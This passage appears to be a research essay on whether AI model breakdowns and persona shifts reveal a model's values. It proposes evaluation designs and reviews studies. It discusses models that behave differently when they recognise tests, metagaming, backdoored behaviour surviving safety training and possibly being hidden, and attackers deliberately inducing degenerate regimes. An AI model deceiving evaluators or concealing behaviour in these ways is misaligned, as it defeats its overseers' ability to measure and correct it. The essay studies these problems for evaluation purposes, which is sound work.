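Nobody needs a theory of breakdown to count it here. If a chatbot recites a stranger's phone number, the harm is the same whether an attention sink or a change of character set it off. What matters is how often the condition arises and how often harm follows. Suppose a service has $N$ sessions a day and a share $e$ of them enters a degenerate regime. If the rate of harmful sessions is $h_1$ in the regime and $h_0$ elsewhere, the expected number of harmful sessions a day is

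$$N\,[\,e\,h_1 + (1-e)\,h_0\,].$$

If 1 in 100,000 sessions enters the regime, a model with 10 million sessions a day will have 100 such sessions daily. If 2% of them turn harmful, that is two a day, or about 730 a year. Ordinary sessions would add about ten a day if one in a million turned harmful. The regime would then account for about a sixth of the harmful sessions but only 0.001% of all sessions.

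An evaluator can learn a good deal about a condition this rare from a small test. A harmful rate of 2% would almost certainly produce at least one failure in 300 trials. If there are no failures, a rate of about 1% is still possible, since 5% of tests at that rate would be clean. In this condition, a 1% rate means one harmful session a day. If 300 trials of ordinary use were clean, there could still be 100,000 harmful sessions a day, and lowering that limit to two would take about 15 million clean trials. So a few hundred trials of a rare condition can be worth the money, provided the evaluator weights the failures by how often the condition occurs.

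Attackers can create these conditions deliberately, so evaluations shouldn't exclude them just because people rarely meet them by accident. Someone who opened 1,000 sessions a day in the regime above would get about 20 harmful ones, and the repetition attack on ChatGPT cost only $200. Agents also reach one of these conditions, long contexts, in normal work. If 1% of the 10 million sessions were long agent runs and 0.1% of those turned harmful, there would be 100 harmful sessions a day. On these assumptions, long contexts deserve far more testing than repeated words.

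### How firmly the persona holds

The context can affect a model's apparent values more than the choice of model does. Chang, Piff and colleagues (2025), in *EigenBench*, had language models judge one another's answers against a written list of values, such as kindness. The models did not see the list when they answered. The method gives more weight to judges that score well themselves, so model $j$'s score is

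$$t_j = \sum_i t_i\,T_{ij},$$

where $T_{ij}$ is the share of judge $i$'s trust that goes to model $j$. The researchers gave five models five personas each (neutral, utilitarian, Taoist, empathetic and corporate) and scored all 25 combinations. The persona explained 79% of the variance in the scores and the model the other 21%.

Chang and colleagues take the 21% as a sign that models have dispositions that persist across prompts. It implies that the typical difference between models was about half as large as the typical difference between personas, which is not negligible. But the split depends on which personas the researchers chose. If the personas had been half as far apart and nothing else had changed, the models' share would have risen to about 52%. The two shares also add up to 100%, so the 21% probably includes cases where a model played one persona unusually well.

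These were coherent answers to ordinary questions, so the result does not measure breakdown. It is still a reason to interpret breakdowns cautiously, because if a strange input leads a model to write as a different character, that character may account for most of what the text seems to show about the model's values.

Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, measured how easily system prompts shift a model's tendencies. They gave 12 models prompts at seven levels, for example from strongly risk-seeking to strongly risk-averse, and estimated each model's position on the scale from its choices. In most cases the position followed the prompt closely, with a correlation of at least 0.9. GPT-4o was harder to shift on introversion, where the correlation was 0.60. Without these prompts, the models' positions differed, and Llama 3.2 was almost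 at the risk-seeking end of the scale.

An evaluation shouldn't penalise every departure from the Assistant persona, because a chatbot that changes its manner on request is working as intended. But the model should keep to the conduct that normally comes with the persona. It should still refuse to help with a poison when it is talking like a pirate, and a model that politely helps with one has failed even though its manner hasn't changed. It would be better to score manner and conduct separately, as Lu and colleagues' angel and demon personas suggest, since they were about equally far from the Assistant but not equally harmful.

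Zare (2026) points out in *Functional Emotion Without Character* that a vicious disposition can be at least as stable as a virtuous one. A persona test measures robustness, so evaluators need other grounds for deciding whether the disposition that persists is worth keeping.

### Whether a breakdown can catch a model that recognises tests

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. It matters because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in real use. The problem seems to be growing in Anthropic's models. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the system card reports signs that test awareness shaped a substantive choice in 43% of automated audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

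These scores come from an investigator with access to the model's internal states and a judge that rates the findings. cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. If awareness suppressed all misconduct in the 43% of transcripts, and the other transcripts were otherwise similar, the true rate of misconduct would be about 1.8 times the measured one. But the most tempting scenarios may also look most like tests, and then the measured rate could be much further off.

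Breakdowns could be useful in alignment evaluations if degenerate prompts kept models from recognising that they were being tested, but there is no known published evidence that they do. A page of repeated words does not resemble a test of honesty, and a model that is losing coherence may be unable to maintain behaviour it adopts for tests. But it is at least as plausible that these prompts make a test easier to recognise, because users rarely ask a model to repeat a word a thousand times and recent models have probably trained on text about researchers who did.

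A model too confused to recognise a test may also be too confused to show how it would treat a customer. The argument for counting this behaviour in evaluations requires a state in which the model can no longer adjust its responses to suit the tester but still acts on its values, and nobody has shown that such a state exists.

Researchers could test whether a model is performing for evaluators by adding a cue to the context. In half of the runs, a note would suggest that the session is a test, and in the other half that a real customer is waiting. The difference in harmful conduct between the halves would measure the cue's effect. If that difference shrank in a degenerate regime while the replies stayed coherent, the regime might be weakening the performance. The researchers would also have to check that the model still used other facts from the context, because the difference would also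 shrink if the model were ignoring the context altogether.

### Mechanical causes and hidden symptoms

A failure with a mechanical cause should still count in a reliability score, but counting it in a score meant to measure values is a serious problem. The attention-sink patch by Yona and colleagues, for example, should improve a model's reliability score. If divergence also counted against the model's values, the patch would improve its values score too, even if the model treated everyone as before.

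Counting a symptom also gives developers a reason to train it away. After Liquid AI's retraining, an evaluator who counted only loops would have recorded a complete success, although many answers still did not finish. Keeping the loops as a warning would have shown which problems the model could not solve.

Safety training may not remove deliberate misconduct. Zare cites 2024 experiments by Hubinger and colleagues in which models kept planted harmful behaviour through safety training. Training against the behaviour could even teach a model to hide it. Likewise, a laboratory that trained its models never to say anything disturbing in a breakdown might change the words without removing their cause.

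*Machine Psychometrics* (Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin, 2026) points out that models can learn the form of good answers from a well-known benchmark without acquiring the tendency it was meant to measure, and recommends generating new test situations automatically. A laboratory studying breakdowns could fix the faults that users encounter but keep some of the conditions that cause breakdowns out of training altogether. It could also keep a copy of the model from before each fix for comparison.

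### What makes an output evidence of a disposition

The same output can come from different dispositions. Zare lists several possible sources of a compliant answer: the model may represent the relevant value, respond to cues that it is in an evaluation, follow a simple refusal mechanism, seek reward or be deceiving the tester. A disturbing answer has just as many possible sources. If $O$ is the output and $D$ is the claim that the model has some disposition, the output changes the odds of the claim according to

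$$\frac{P(D\mid O)}{P(\text{not } D\mid O)} = \frac{P(O\mid D)}{P(O\mid \text{not } D)} \times \frac{P(D)}{P(\text{not } D)}.$$

Training on stories about threatening machines could lead even a harmless model to write threats when it breaks down. Suppose it did so in 2% of its breakdowns, and a model hostile to people, trained on the same stories, did so in 3%. If we initially thought there was a 1% chance that a model was hostile, one threat would raise that to about 1.5%. A thousand breakdowns would be more informative, because the hostile model would write about 30 threats and the harmless one about 20. But interpreting the count requires knowing both rates, and nobody has measured how often a model known to be harmless writes threats when it breaks down.

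An output should at least recur before anyone bases a claim on it, but chatbots meet that standard easily. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* sampled 20 answers to each of over 2,000 dilemmas at temperature 1. It found that where people were evenly divided, a model's answers agreed with one another more than 91% of the time on average. An answer that recurs across samples from one prompt may therefore reflect the prompt's wording rather than a disposition of the model.

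The behaviour should also persist when the wording and format change. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, compared how 24 models ranked 16 values in the abstract with the values they favoured in concrete dilemmas. When the models had to choose one side every time, the two rankings for Llama 3.1 405B had a correlation of about 0.2. When they could call two abstract values equal or say that it depended, its correlation rose to about 0.7. When they had the same freedom in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models. An evaluator could therefore reach a different conclusion about whether a model follows its stated values by changing the permitted answers.

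A behaviour counts as a trait of a particular model only if it also sets that model apart from others under the same conditions. Chang and colleagues found that how models compare can depend on the questions. Among five models, Grok 4 ranked fourth for kindness on questions from Reddit but second on requests that volunteers had written for a chatbot. The scores changed little when different models rewrote a list of conservative values. Comparisons of breakdowns would need to vary the test at least this much before they could show that one model is worse than another.

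Finally, the behaviour should predict what the model does in ordinary use. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues offer the most developed method for testing this. They start from the fact that too much of a tendency can be as harmful as too little. In one of their examples, a model chooses between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The second option has the highest expected value, but an overly cautious model takes the $10 and a reckless one takes the long shot. They model the chance of success as

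$$P = A\,\sigma\big(a(\theta - b_l)\big)\,\sigma\big(a(b_u - \theta)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

where $\theta$ is the strength of the model's tendency, $b_l$ and $b_u$ are the limits of the range that suits the task, $a$ sets how sharply success falls off, and $A$ makes the highest value 1. In this example, the range runs from −3 to 1 on a scale of risk aversion. With a standard setting for $a$, the formula gives a model at −1 a 100% chance of success, a model at 1 about 54%, and a model at 3 about 4%.

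They then predicted which questions 12 models would get right on six existing benchmarks, including law school and civil service exams. Adding labels for the tendencies that each question called on improved predictions on unseen benchmarks by 0.019, on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This means that, given one question a model got right and one it got wrong, the predictor ranked the first higher in about two more cases out of a hundred. Predictions improved for 10 of the 12 models. The labels did not reliably improve predictions on benchmarks that the predictor had already seen.

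That is a small gain, and it comes from labels on the questions. The predictor did not receive each model's measured tendency as an input, so the result is only indirect evidence that a tendency measured in one setting carries over to another. A score from breakdowns would also have to carry over to other settings, and from much stranger conditions.

Evaluators should also consider how the model interpreted its situation. Zare distinguishes the actual situation from the system's estimate of it, because two systems with the same dispositions will act differently if one misreads the situation. Claude Opus 5 apparently read some bare formatting marks as the start of a document to complete. A cruel scene in a story it wrote because of that mistake is weaker evidence of its values than the same words addressed to someone it recognised as a user, though either could upset the person reading them.

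### Disturbing a model and letting it recover

Zare proposes an experiment that could distinguish a stable disposition from a temporary push. Researchers disturb a system for some time, stop, and measure whether it returns to its earlier behaviour in situations that do not repeat the original prompt or reward. A return alone is weak evidence of a stable disposition, because any system may drift back once the pressure stops. The experiment therefore needs a control that behaved the same way before the disturbance but acquired that behaviour differently.

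Chang and colleagues happen to have made a suitable pair of models. They scored Llama 3.1 8B on a list of values that described a loving character. The original model scored 1426 without the list in its prompt and 1579 with it, and a version trained on the list scored 1573. The two improved versions score almost the same, though one depends on text in its context and the other on changes to the model itself.

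One could give both versions the same long run of repeated words, then ask ordinary personal questions without repeating the list. If $s_0$ is a version's score before the disturbance, $s_d$ its score during it and $s_k$ its score $k$ questions later, the share it has recovered is

$$R_k = \frac{s_k - s_d}{s_0 - s_d}.$$

A version that fell from 80 to 30 and climbed back to 70 would have recovered 80% of its loss. If the trained version recovered faster than the prompted one, that would suggest training had given it a more stable disposition. If both recovered equally, the experiment would not have shown a difference between them.

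This is harder to apply to language models because a chatbot without a separate memory carries nothing from one moment to the next except its context. If the researchers delete the repeated words, the model is exactly as it was before, so its perfect recovery isn't informative. They have to leave the words in place and stop adding to them. Or they can alter the model's internal states directly for a while, then stop but keep the text it wrote in the meantime.

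This proposal has no results yet. It would also measure only stability, so a loving model and a spiteful one could both pass.

### What the laboratories test now

The laboratories' main tests use coherent requests and situations. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists sections of Anthropic's November card on biological threats, cybersecurity, influence campaigns and *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Anthropic also runs an automated alignment assessment. For Claude Mythos 5, released in June with Fable 5, Anthropic reported a low level of misaligned behaviour, a category that includes deceiving users and helping them with misuse. In separate simulations, Anthropic tested models from six companies for harmful compliance and for pursuing their own motives, such as protecting another model.

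Some of Anthropic's other work comes closer to measuring breakdown, such as its tracking of distress during training and its April results on conversations between copies of a model. These results are mostly relevant to model welfare or training faults, and none establishes a link between breakdown and values.

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra partly on real, difficult requests from its own services and from people who tried to make the model misbehave. These tests are more realistic, but realistic samples contain few rare conditions. If 1 request in 100,000 is degenerate, a random sample of 10,000 has only about a 10% chance of including one. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also covers *metagaming*, in which a model reasons about how someone will grade or reward it. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added that finding no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

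Google is the only one of the three known to have published divergence rates for several generations of its models, most recently for Gemini 2.5. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which sets out how it handles severe risks, is organised around capability levels. A model's tendency to break down does not fit naturally into that scheme.

Repeating the divergence test would take little effort. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists 16 Gemini cards that the company published or updated in 2026, some of them for image or audio models. Running the earlier test's 3,750 prompts once for each card would require 60,000 replies and would show whether divergence becomes more or less common over time. The result belongs in the security section of a card, next to the rate of memorised text.

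### A study that would settle the question about values

The main obstacle to inferring values from breakdowns is that nobody knows the models' values independently. Researchers could address this by training models to have values they had chosen. They would start with one open base model, give it ordinary post-training, and make 40 versions that differ in one respect. They would train half to put an operator's profit above a customer's safety during long agent tasks, and use the same tasks to train the other half to do the opposite. All 40 should score about the same on standard safety tests, so that an ordinary evaluation wouldn't reveal the difference.

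The tasks should come from two unrelated fields. Twenty versions could learn from insurance cases and twenty from pharmacy cases, with both values equally represented in each group. The researchers would collect about a thousand outputs from every version in each of five conditions: long repetition, high temperature, a missing chat template, an overfull context and conversation with a copy. They would vary the wording and random seed, and collect the same amount of ordinary conversation for comparison.

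A judge program would learn to recognise the two values from the insurance versions' breakdowns, then guess which value each pharmacy version has. Because the field changes, the judge couldn't succeed just by spotting phrases a model recited from its training cases. Random guessing would get at least 15 of the 20 right only about 2% of the time. A second judge would do the same with the ordinary conversations, and researchers would check both sets of guesses against how the versions behaved in new agent tasks.

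| Which outputs reveal the hidden value | What follows for evaluations |
|---|---|
| Breakdowns only | Breakdowns should count as evidence about values |
| Both, equally well | Ordinary tests are enough and easier to interpret |
| Ordinary conversations only | Breakdown hides the value |
| Neither | There is no reason to count breakdowns as evidence about values |

If breakdowns did reveal the value, the researchers should rerun the long-repetition tests with the attention-sink patch in place. If the patched model no longer diverged, there would be no breakdown to judge, which would show that the mechanical fault had made the value visible. The fault and the value would then both be real, and a laboratory would have reason to keep an unpatched copy of the model for testing.

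A positive result would apply most directly to values deliberately trained into a model. Values that arise by accident might be weaker or more scattered, so the next step would be to use the same judge on models already in public use and see whether it predicts their behaviour in new tasks. A negative result would be harder to dismiss, because if breakdowns cannot reveal a value that researchers deliberately trained into 20 models, there is little reason to expect them to reveal one nobody knows about.
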